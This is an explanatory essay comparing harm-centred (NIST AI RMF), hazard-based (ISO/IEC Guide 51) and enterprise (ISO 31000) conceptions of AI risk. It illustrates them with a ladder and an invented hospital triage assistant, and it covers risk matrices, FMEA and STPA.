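# Harm to People, Engineering Hazards and Organisational Objectives: Three Conceptions of AI Risk

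## Three definitions of risk and an example to test them

AI risk refers to the losses that artificial intelligence systems may cause, and to the work of estimating and limiting those losses. The term has no single agreed meaning. The people who write rules and guidance for AI took their idea of risk from older fields, chiefly product safety and corporate management, which had never settled on one definition. A hospital, the company that sold it a piece of software and the regulator who oversees them both can each assess the risk of that software and measure different things.

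They may differ over whose loss counts, how to trace a loss to its cause, how to measure likelihood, and who decides what is acceptable. A conception of risk is a set of answers to these questions. Three conceptions matter here, each with a one-sentence definition at its core.

### The definitions

The newest definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for voluntary use on 26 January 2023 (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*, 2023). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's first chapter, defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences. Those consequences may be good or bad, a point NIST adapted from ISO 31000. For bad consequences, NIST adds a narrower formula, adapted from a US government circular on information management,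 in which risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is. This formula expresses the harm-centred conception, in which one judges risk by the harm that people, groups, organisations, society or the environment may suffer.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice now at the head of the document, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to instruct NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's definition of risk contains none of these terms.

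The second definition comes from product safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51 for committees that draft safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as a combination of the "probability of occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, traces the same sentence to the 1999 edition of Guide 51. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Engineers who use this hazard-based conception first identify hazards, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm that each could lead to.

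The third definition belongs to general management and began in Australia and New Zealand, which had shared a risk management standard, AS/NZS 4360, since 1995. In 2005 ISO set up a working group to write an international standard and gave it the 2004 edition of AS/NZS 4360 as a first draft, according to the preface of Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2009). The resulting standard, ISO 31000:2009, kept the process for managing risk but redefined risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The revised edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), keeps that definition. A third edition is at the committee draft stage, according to the project page for ISO's *Risk management*.

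In the enterprise conception, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, following ISO's definition. ISO's companion vocabulary, which India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO 31073 : 2022* (2022), defines uncertainty as a complete or partial lack of information. An effect, for ISO, is a deviation from the expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. A company that beats its sales forecast by a fifth has therefore experienced an effect of uncertainty, as has one that falls short by a fifth. Standards Australia's *AS ISO 31000:2018* (2018), which is identical to the ISO standard, gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value".

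| Conception | Risk is | What must be at stake | Do gains count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-centred (NIST, AI RMF) | a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences | people, groups, organisations, society or the environment | In the general formula, yes; in the formula for harm, no |
| Hazard-based (ISO/IEC, Guide 51) | the combination of the probability of harm and its severity | health, property or the environment | No |
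| Enterprise (ISO, ISO 31000) | the effect of uncertainty on objectives | an organisation's objectives | Yes |

The three definitions are similar in form. ISO notes that people usually express risk through its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood, so an analyst using any of the three estimates how likely something is and how much it would matter. The definitions differ on what counts as a consequence. Suppose a bank's lending software turns down creditworthy applicants from one district. NIST lists threats to civil liberties and rights among the negative impacts of AI, so the refusals belong in an AI RMF assessment. On a plain reading, Guide 51 does not cover them, because nobody's health has suffered and no property has been damaged. Under ISO 31000, they count if they affect one of the bank's objectives, such as lawful conduct or growth in that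 district.

Researchers who study the most capable AI systems have tended to prefer Guide 51. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the sequence of steps in ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for their content, because their first concern is human life and physical integrity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, put ISO 31000 in a footnote because many experts object to counting gains as risk, and because the standard deals with an organisation's own risk while advanced AI endangers society at large. Both papers have this preference because they are about safety. A hospital that buys a single AI tool also has to balance its budget and keep its staff, so its managers may well want one method that covers all of these concerns.

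### The vocabulary, on a ladder

A household ladder is enough to explain the remaining terms. The example comes from *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which contains guidelines for national authorities that check consumer products.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. With a ladder, the hazard is height, because a climber can fall. Nobody is exposed to that hazard while the ladder hangs on a garage wall. The *hazardous situation* begins when someone climbs it. If a rung snaps, that is a *hazardous event*, and if the climber falls and breaks a wrist, the broken wrist is the *harm*.

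Official usage is inconsistent on this point. The European Commission treats falling off as the ladder's intrinsic hazard, whereas in ISO/IEC terminology the fall is an event. The terms are even easier to confuse in French, where *risque* can mean the hazard as well as the risk, according to Electropedia. Keeping the terms apart is useful in practice because a designer can lower the ladder, strengthen the rung or give the climber something to grab, and each remedy acts at a different point.

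*Severity* is how bad the harm would be. The EU's current rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), divide it into four levels. Level 1 covers injuries that basic first aid can treat, and level 4 covers those that kill or leave the victim with more than about 10% disability. An ordinary broken wrist fits level 2, which covers injuries that may need a hospital visit but heal more or less completely within six months.

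*Likelihood* is the chance of something happening. ISO prefers this word to "probability" because English speakers often take "probability" in a purely mathematical sense, while a likelihood may also be a judgement in words, such as "rare". Guide 51 uses "probability", which there depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

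The EU method turns all this into arithmetic. An official describes the accident as a short series of steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies them. Suppose that over the ladder's lifetime there is 1 chance in 50 that a rung snaps under somebody, then 1 in 4 that the climber fails to catch hold and falls, then 1 in 10 that the fall breaks a wrist (the figures are illustrative). The product is

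1/50 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 1/2,000,

and the grid in the European Commission's regulation makes a level 2 harm at that probability a medium risk. Now suppose that one such fall in 400 is fatal. The probability of a death is 1/50 × 1/4 × 1/400, or 1/80,000. A death is forty times less likely than a broken wrist, yet the grid rates it a high risk because the severity is at level 4. The official then goes by the higher of the two ratings. Neither the worst injury nor the most frequent one settles the matter alone.

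A *control* is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its current level. Rubber feet on the ladder and a friend who holds it steady are both controls. ISO notes that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. For example, the friend might walk away.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after measures have been taken. Because some risk always remains, ISO/IEC advise the writers of standards against using "safe" as a mere label and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The traditions differ slightly over which measures count. In Guide 51, they are measures that eliminate hazards or reduce risk. NIST takes its definition from another ISO vocabulary, in which residual risk is what remains after "risk treatment". This term is broader because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it includes transferring a risk to someone else or simply accepting it. A building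 firm that insures itself against injury claims has therefore treated a risk, even though its painter is as likely to fall off a ladder as before.

### A hospital with an AI triage assistant

Unlike someone climbing a ladder, who usually knows about the height and has chosen to go up, a patient ranked by software may not know that the software exists. This is also true of the patients in the following example, in which the hospital and all its numbers are invented.

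The hospital sees 100,000 patients a year. Of these, 2,000 have a time-critical condition, such as a stroke, in which delay can be fatal. Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. Nurses used to do it alone, and they missed 6% of the time-critical cases, or 120 patients a year. Their miss rate was the same in every group of patients.

The hospital then introduced an AI triage assistant, a program that helps decide who needs a doctor first. The assistant misses 5% of time-critical cases, or 100 patients a year. It misses 4% of time-critical patients who speak the majority language and 14% of those who speak a minority language.

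| Time-critical patients | Number a year | Nurses alone missed | The assistant misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language | 1,800 | 108 (6%) | 72 (4%) |
| Minority-language | 200 | 12 (6%) | 28 (14%) |
| All | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 100 (5%) |

One in ten missed patients dies because the staff did not recognise the condition in time. The assistant also saves the hospital $3 million a year. The example leaves out false alarms, in which a nurse or the assistant wrongly treats a patient as urgent. A real hospital would have to count these because they take up beds and doctors' time.

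Someone with the harm-centred conception would ask who is better or worse off than before, by how much and with what probability, and whether fewer misses overall can make up for more misses among the minority-language patients. A safety engineer would ask what sequence of events puts a patient with a stroke in the ordinary queue, how probable each step is, and which change to the system would interrupt it. A manager who follows ISO 31000 would ask what the hospital is trying to achieve, and how far the missed patients and the $3 million could move it towards or away from those objectives.

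## Harm to people as the measure of risk in the NIST framework

The hospital's assistant misses fewer patients than the nurses did, but it misses more of those who speak a minority language. Both facts belong in an AI RMF assessment because NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. NIST formed this broad definition by combining older ones.

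### A definition made from older ones

NIST drew on ISO 31000 and on Circular A-130, a 2016 document from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An organisation using ISO 31000 assesses risk against its objectives, but NIST left the objectives out. In the AI RMF, a death in a hospital waiting room counts as a loss whatever the hospital's objectives are.

The AI RMF covers harm to a wide range of people, but it assigns the management of risk to organisations. NIST quotes ISO's definition of risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". The hospital's managers would therefore assess a risk borne by patients, such as a woman whose stroke goes unrecognised.

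The AI RMF also includes the concerns of product safety and its hazard-based conception of risk. Safety is one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as privacy and fairness. NIST uses a definition from an ISO/IEC technical specification, under which a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Guide 51 is meant to protect much the same things. NIST gives these concerns some precedence, since it wants organisations to deal most urgently with risks of serious injury or death.

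NIST changed its definition of risk little while drafting the framework, but it expanded the list of who or what could be harmed. The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, released for comment in December 2021, already describes risk as a composite of probability and consequences. It explains that NIST wanted to include gains because people develop AI to achieve good outcomes. The paper lists risks to individuals, groups, organisations and society. NIST later added communities, the environment and the planet.

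NIST also changed how it classifies the people who might suffer harm. In 2021 it called them a "fourth audience" for its guidance, after those who build, deploy and evaluate AI, and described them as a "key motivating factor" in writing it. In version 1.0, NIST groups them with trade associations, researchers, standards bodies and advocacy groups in a separate audience that informs the main one. Members of this group can help set boundaries for how AI operates, but organisations are free to ignore them because the framework is voluntary.

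NIST gave catastrophic risk more prominence in the concept paper than in version 1.0. The concept paper discussed managing the combined risk from unlikely but very damaging effects, and keeping increasingly powerful AI systems aligned. In version 1.0, NIST mentions catastrophic risks mainly to say that where they are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage them.

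### Three classes of harm

A diagram in the AI RMF sorts potential harms into three classes. NIST presents them as examples, so the list is open.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harm to people | For an individual: civil liberties, rights, physical or psychological safety, economic opportunity. For a group: discrimination against part of the population. For society: democratic participation, access to education |
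| Harm to an organisation | Disrupted business operations, security breaches, monetary loss, damage to reputation |
| Harm to an ecosystem | Damage to the global financial system, supply chains, natural resources, the environment or the planet |

The framework uses "ecosystem" in an unusually broad sense that covers banks as well as forests. One event can fall into several classes. A missed stroke harms the patient, a pattern of missed strokes among minority-language speakers harms a group, and the newspaper story that follows harms the hospital. The diagram has no ranking or weights, so a hospital could list the newspaper story beside the missed strokes without marking either as more serious.

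Researchers were drawing similar distinctions at about the same time. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond the Individual* (2021), separated harm to a person from harm to a group and harm to an interest of society at large, such as equality or the rule of law. Smuha argued that legal systems built around individual complaints deal poorly with harm to society, because it may not hurt any one person enough for them to complain. Renee Shelby and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), reviewed 172 pieces of computing research and found five kinds of harm: demeaning portrayals of a group, unfair distribution of goods such as jobs and loans, worse service for some users, harm between people (such as stalking with the help of software), and damage to society. The assistant's 14% miss rate would count as worse service in this scheme.

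### Harm without a malfunction

People who deal with AI incidents usually start from something that has gone wrong. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), for example, covers attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI.) An assessor can find risk under the AI RMF without any such attack or harm, because its definition of risk requires only an event, its consequences and a probability.

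Suppose a police force uses face recognition to identify everyone at a lawful demonstration. The threat to civil liberties is greatest if the software makes no mistakes and the officers use it exactly as its maker intended. Raising its accuracy from 90% to 99% would make the harm worse. This is the best argument for the harm-centred conception, because testing for faults would not reveal the problem.

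The hospital's case is less clear-cut because it depends on what the contract requires. The standard that NIST quotes defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If the contract allows the assistant to miss 5% of time-critical patients overall, the assistant performs as required, even though it misses 14% of those who speak a minority language. It would breach a contract that set the same 5% limit for each language group. An assessor who begins by asking who might suffer is more likely to think of setting a limit for each group.

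Safety engineers also recognise hazards in products that work as intended. A kitchen knife is a hazard because it is sharp, and Guide 51 applies to it even when it cuts perfectly. But the AI RMF covers more kinds of loss. The losses of the demonstrators and of the applicants whom the bank refused seem to fall outside Guide 51.

Neither the demonstrators nor the patients use the software that affects them. NIST warns that the communities at risk "are not always direct users of a system". A vendor who surveyed the triage assistant's users would hear from nurses, who might be very happy with it, but not from patients.

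Some harm arises only when many organisations make the same choice. If only one hospital uses the assistant, a patient it misses may get the right answer at the next hospital. If every hospital in the region uses it, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. According to Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*, NIST's guidance on generative AI includes "harmful bias and homogenization" among twelve risks. A hospital that looked only at its own patients would have trouble detecting homogenization.

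### The triage assistant, group by group

NIST notes that measures of accuracy may include separate results for different segments of the data. For the hospital, the separate results give a different picture from the total. One in ten missed patients dies because of the miss, so each figure for deaths is a tenth of the figure for misses.

| | Majority-language | Minority-language | All |
|---|---|---|---|
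| Time-critical patients a year | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Change in missed patients | 36 fewer | 16 more | 20 fewer |
| Expected deaths from misses, nurses alone | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Expected deaths from misses, with the assistant | 7.2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Deaths per 1,000 time-critical patients, nurses alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 time-critical patients, with the assistant | 4 | 14 | 5 |

The assistant saves two lives a year in total, but it raises the chance that a time-critical minority-language patient dies because of a miss from 6 in 1,000 to 14 in 1,000.

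With the assistant, there are 36 fewer misses among the majority and 16 more among minority-language patients. For someone willing to trade one group's misses against the other's, the assistant is worse overall only if they give an additional miss in the minority more than 2.25 times (36/16) the weight of an avoided miss in the majority. Others would reject the trade whatever the weights, because they think a hospital should not improve care for one group by making it worse for another. The AI RMF does not settle this disagreement. NIST says that analyses of trade-offs can show how large they are, "but they do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff".

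Even the gain in the total depends on who lives near the hospital. Minority-language speakers make up 10% of its time-critical patients. At a hospital where they made up 20%, the assistant's overall miss rate would be

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%,

which is exactly the nurses' rate. Above that share, the assistant would miss more patients than the nurses did. The vendor could sell identical software to two hospitals and save lives at one while costing lives at the other. A vendor who reported only the average from its own tests would give neither hospital the means to tell.

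The breakdown also suggests a better option than the two the hospital has tried. If nurses alone assessed minority-language patients and the assistant helped with everyone else, the hospital would miss 12 + 72 = 84 patients a year, compared with 100 now and 120 before. Separate procedures for two language groups might raise legal and practical problems. But a manager who had seen only the fall from 120 to 100 would have had no reason to look for this option.

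### Why the spread matters as well as the average

An average for a group can mislead just as an average for the whole hospital can. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined how researchers test hiring software for unfairness. They used a definition from risk science, the general study of risk analysis, in which risk combines the severity of an activity's consequences with uncertainty about them. Of 21 common fairness metrics, 20 measure only the severity of the unfairness. Researchers had reported 28 sets of results using these metrics, 21 of them as single figures with no estimate of variability.

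Suppose the hospital's managers regard any miss rate above 10% as harmful. The 1,800 majority-language patients have an average miss rate of 4%, or 72 misses. If they all face that rate, none of them faces a rate above the limit. But the 72 misses might also consist of 30 among 1,500 patients with typical symptoms (2%) and 42 among 300 with unusual ones (14%). The average is still 4%, but one patient in six faces a miss rate above the limit.

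For minority-language patients, whose average miss rate is 14%, a wider spread has the opposite effect. If all 200 face the same rate, all are above the limit. Suppose instead that the assistant misses 6 of the 150 who arrive by day (4%) and 22 of the 50 who arrive at night, when no interpreter is on duty (44%). The average is unchanged, but three in four patients are now below the limit and the rest are in serious danger. The remedy also changes, because a night interpreter might solve most of the problem.

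Wilson and colleagues show the same two effects with rates of selection for jobs, then apply the idea to real software. In an earlier experiment, two of the researchers added names suggesting a race and gender to the résumés of equally qualified candidates and had language models rank them. For one model, GritLM, they later counted the top 50 candidates for each job as selected, compared the selection rates of Black men and white men, and divided the lower rate by the higher. A result of 1 means equal treatment, and a result below 0.8 suggests discrimination under a rule of thumb in US employment practice.

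The average was 0.763, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.768. Individual results varied far more than that narrow interval might suggest, from 0.042, which is almost total exclusion of one group, to 1, and 55% of them fell below 0.8. An employer could not tell from the average alone how often to expect a fair shortlist.

The threshold for discrimination affects the estimate even more. With 50 places, a split of 20 to 30 is the smallest statistically significant gap, and it gives a ratio of about 0.67. By that standard, harm occurred in only 21% of cases. Wilson and colleagues therefore put the chance of harm between 20% and 57%. A larger sample of résumés would barely narrow this range, because most of its width comes from disagreement about what counts as discrimination. Wilson and colleagues also rate their knowledge as weak, because the experiment included no human reviewers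 and simplified how employers hire.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of threshold. The assistant recognises 96% of time-critical patients who speak the majority language and 86% of those who speak a minority language. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But the assistant misses 14% of the minority-language patients and 4% of the majority-language ones, a ratio of 3.5. Both ratios are accurate, so a vendor could quote the first and a patients' group the second.

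### Objections to the harm-centred conception

An assessor working from an open list of harms cannot tell when the work is complete. Other bodies have made such lists much longer. *Appendix 1 Harm Benefit Category Tables*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, includes dehumanisation, harassment, loss of autonomy and "invalidation" (dismissing a group's feelings or experiences). Two competent assessors could draw up very different lists for the same triage assistant, and a hospital could not easily prove that it had considered everything. A closed list would solve that problem, but it would mean deciding in advance that some losses do not matter. The open list seems the better choice for a voluntary framework, because forgetting a harm does not by itself break a rule, but it would be a much weaker basis for a law that imposes fines.

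A more serious weakness is that the definition gives no method for connecting a system to a harm. The AI RMF organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means establishing the context and identifying the risks in it, which is far less specific than the ladder calculation, where an official writes down each step from a broken rung to a broken wrist. The hospital knows that the assistant misses 14% of minority-language patients, but not whether the cause is a shortage of such patients in the training data, poor translation of their symptoms, or nurses who trust the software too much. Each cause calls for a different control, and the managers cannot choose one from the harm figures alone. Some safety engineers have extended hazard analysis to social harms for this reason.

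NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game the existing measures. Risk measured in a laboratory may differ from risk in use. A developer and its customer may measure risk in incompatible ways, and the developer may not disclose its method. Opaque systems make risk harder to measure.

NIST adds that an AI system which replaces or assists people needs a human baseline, which is hard to establish because people and machines perform tasks differently. The invented hospital has an unusually good baseline because it knows that the nurses missed 6% of each group. Many real hospitals may never have recorded missed cases by language. Without that record, a manager who saw that the assistant served minority-language patients badly could not show that it served them worse than the nurses had.

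NIST warns that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low. This is sensible, but it gives little guidance to a manager who must decide soon. The roadmap that accompanies the framework lists, among NIST's priorities, developing standard methods for evaluating risk, guidance on trade-offs and on setting risk tolerances, and a way to find out whether the AI RMF works. Progress has been slow on at least the evaluation methods. In August 2026 NIST was still asking for comments on an initial draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

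Finally, a "composite measure" needs a scale for the magnitude of each consequence, and NIST supplies none. An organisation can compare 36 avoided misses with 16 additional ones because both are misses, but there is no agreed way to add a death, a breach of privacy and a loss of public trust. Assigning points to each would only hide the organisation's judgement in a number. Wilson and colleagues propose a report card with separate entries for severity, random variation and lack of knowledge, though they still finish with an overall rating and have not yet tested whether readers find the card useful. Separate entries also seem better for different kinds of harm because they keep that judgement visible, although they leave decision-makers without a total.

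A common reply to several of these objections is that NIST intends the framework "to augment existing risk practices" and tells organisations to follow the rules and definitions of harm that already exist in their sector. For safety, NIST advises them to learn from transport and healthcare. A hospital can therefore use the AI RMF to decide whose losses to examine, then use medical safety engineering to find the causes. This reply is convincing for hospitals, which have an established safety practice. It is much less convincing for a firm that sells a companionship chatbot, because its sector may have no established definition of harm for the framework to augment. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

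### The revision ordered in July 2025

The future of the list of harms is uncertain because the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* orders NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The order appears in a part of the plan about free speech and "American values". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as part of an attempt to combat "perceived ideological bias in AI".

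Taken literally, the instruction would barely change the conception of risk, since neither the definition nor the diagram of harms contains any of these terms. NIST would have more to change elsewhere. The chapter on its audience recommends "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams" and lists equity among the values that people must balance. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes".

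NIST could remove much more if it edits by subject instead of by phrase. The diagram includes discrimination against part of the population as an example of group harm, and the list of what can be harmed includes the environment and the planet. The hospital's assessors would still have grounds to investigate the 14% miss rate, because a missed stroke threatens an individual's physical safety and because reporting accuracy separately for each segment of the data doesn't require any mention of equity. The greater loss would be in cases without physical injury, such as the bank that refuses creditworthy applicants from one district. US law on lending discrimination would still apply to the bank, but an organisation that relied on the AI RMF to list its risks might no longer find discrimination there. NIST's guidance on bias had already become less detailed before the order. Tech Policy Press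 reported that the agency cut back the specific actions against harmful bias between the draft and the final version of its generative AI guidance, released in July 2024.

NIST's website does not support reports on several other websites that the agency has already published an "AI RMF 2.0". In August 2026 NIST described the revised version as "in progress". The agency has since renamed its general page on AI, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The next version may not be numbered 2.0, because NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision. A minor revision would be version 1.1. NIST also continues to build on the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a companion document on AI in critical infrastructure.

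## How safety engineers trace a hazard to a harm

The AI RMF gives the hospital a reason to worry about its assistant missing 14% of time-critical minority-language patients, but no procedure for finding out why this happens. Safety engineers have several such procedures. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates safety engineering to around the Second World War, when military operators realised that avoidable design flaws caused many accidents.

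The case of one missed patient shows how the procedures work. A woman who speaks a minority language arrives at two in the morning with a stroke. No interpreter is on duty, so she describes her symptoms to a translation program, which passes the text to the assistant. The assistant ranks her as routine, the nurse accepts the ranking, and she waits three hours.

### From hazard to harm

In Guide 51's terms, the hazard is the assistant's potential to rank an urgent patient as routine. It exists even when the waiting room is empty. The hazardous situation begins when the woman walks in and her treatment depends on the ranking. The hazardous event occurs when the nurse accepts the wrong ranking. The harm is the brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented.

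Accidents depend partly on luck, so an engineer who starts from the harm and works only on accidents that have happened can miss hazards. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear power plant. The plant's engineers control whether it releases radioactive material, but they may not control the wind or the distance to the nearest city, which may determine whether a release kills anyone. In the hospital, a doctor might reach the woman in time because the night happened to be quiet. Nobody would record an accident, although the assistant had made the same mistake.

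Failures are a poor starting point too, because a part can fail harmlessly or do harm without failing. For this reason, a presentation on the website of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguishes unreliable systems from unsafe ones. If the assistant crashes twice a week and the nurses take over each time, it is unreliable but not necessarily unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas collect cases of the opposite kind. In one, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software switched, as designed, to a missile in a better position, which was live. In another, the legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

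Leveson and Thomas therefore define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. This is closer to what Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation than to what it calls a hazard. For the hospital, their hazard would be "a time-critical patient is waiting in the ordinary queue", however the patient got there.

The word "hazard" has another meaning in AI policy. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident. An incident involves actual harm, which includes injury, violations of human rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. If a doctor reached the woman in time, the OECD would call the episode a hazard, while an engineer using Guide 51 would call it a hazardous event that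 did no harm. The OECD's usage suits a register of near misses, because people can report an episode more easily than a latent property of a machine.

### The risk matrix

Many engineers combine severity and likelihood into one rating using a matrix like the one in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for weapons and other defence systems. The edition now in force is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), but the matrix below is from the 2012 text.

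| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" covers an injury that causes no lost workdays, or a loss below $100,000. To rate probability, engineers should use measured frequencies when available and verbal descriptions otherwise. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist.

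A missed stroke can kill, so it is catastrophic, and at ten deaths a year it is also frequent, which makes the risk High. The risk was also High when the nurses worked alone and twelve patients a year died, and it would stay High until a death became unlikely over the assistant's whole working life. The matrix is therefore almost useless for deciding whether the assistant is better than the nurses, though it can help the hospital decide which of forty hazards to tackle first.

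The severity scale also reflects a judgement about what matters. The Department of Defense put a $10 million loss in the same category as a death, and its categories do not mention discrimination. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses a version adapted for AI, in which "critical" includes discrimination or manipulation that may cause mental or physical harm.

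Khlaaf's example resembles the triage assistant. A program that detects skin cancer was trained on data that underrepresented some groups of patients, so it is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard critical and probable, which makes it a High risk in the matrix above. It is less clear how an assessor should arrive at "probable", and Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the probability of such failures in AI is an open problem.

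### Failure mode and effects analysis

A matrix ranks hazards but doesn't find their causes. One of the oldest methods for finding them is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. It starts from the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and works outwards to the effects of their failure.

The analyst lists what each part or step has to do and then the ways in which it could go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst describes the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10, identifies the cause and scores how often it occurs, then notes any existing control and scores how hard the failure is to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the highest numbers get attention first. (Rismani and colleagues word the detection scale the other way round, from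 least to most likely to detect, but then the failures that staff notice most easily would come out as the most urgent.)

Part of an FMEA for the night on which the woman arrived might look like this, with invented scores.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Cause | Occurrence | Existing control | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate symptoms | "Dead arm" becomes "tired arm" | Stroke patient joins the ordinary queue | 10 | Nobody tested the program on medical speech | 5 | None at night | 9 | 450 |
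| Rank the patient | Urgent patient ranked as routine | Stroke patient joins the ordinary queue | 10 | Too few minority-language patients in the training data | 4 | Nurse reviews the ranking | 6 | 240 |
| Display the ranking | Screen freezes | Nurses sort patients unaided | 3 | Overloaded server | 6 | Nurses notice at once | 1 | 18 |

The hospital would start with the translation program. The table is already more useful than the figures for harm, because each row lists a cause that somebody could investigate and remove.

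The scores deserve less trust. They are ranks rather than measurements, so multiplying them can give very different failures the same risk priority number. For example, a rare but fatal failure that scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection gets 60, and so does a daily nuisance that scores 2, 10 and 3.

Khlaaf's more basic objection to using FMEA for AI is that engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts wear out at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of design flaws. A researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that a large model has no clear internal boundaries, so an analyst cannot easily divide it into functions. Both objections are strong when the analyst is looking inside the model, but weaker for the steps around it, such as translation and display, where the hospital can still say what each step should do.

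### System-theoretic process analysis

The FMEA table lists the nurse's review as a control on the assistant. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines whether the nurse can exercise that control. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when no part fails. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps.

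The analyst first asks the stakeholders which losses they want to prevent, then identifies the hazards that could lead to them. At the hospital, the loss is a patient's death or lasting injury, and the hazard is a time-critical patient waiting in the ordinary queue. The analyst reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that no time-critical patient may wait in the ordinary queue. A further constraint is that if one does, staff must notice while treatment can still help.

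The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The hospital's managers set procedures for the nurses, and the nurses assign patients to queues. Information about the patients goes up to the nurses, partly through the translation program and the assistant. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing this control structure can expose flaws. Here the analyst might notice that nobody tells the nurses when a patient from the ordinary queue turns out to have had a stroke. Without that feedback, a nurse could work with the assistant for years without learning that it is worse for some patients than others.

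In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Someone does not take it | The nurse does not put a patient with a stroke in the urgent queue |
| Someone takes it in the wrong circumstances | The nurse puts a patient with a sprained ankle in the urgent queue while a patient with a stroke needs the only free doctor |
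| Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse moves a patient with a stroke to the urgent queue after three hours |
| Someone stops it too soon or continues it too long | The nurse stops checking on a waiting patient before a doctor is free |

The sprained ankle is a false alarm. The running example's calculations omit false alarms, but the four categories make them hard for the analyst to leave out here.

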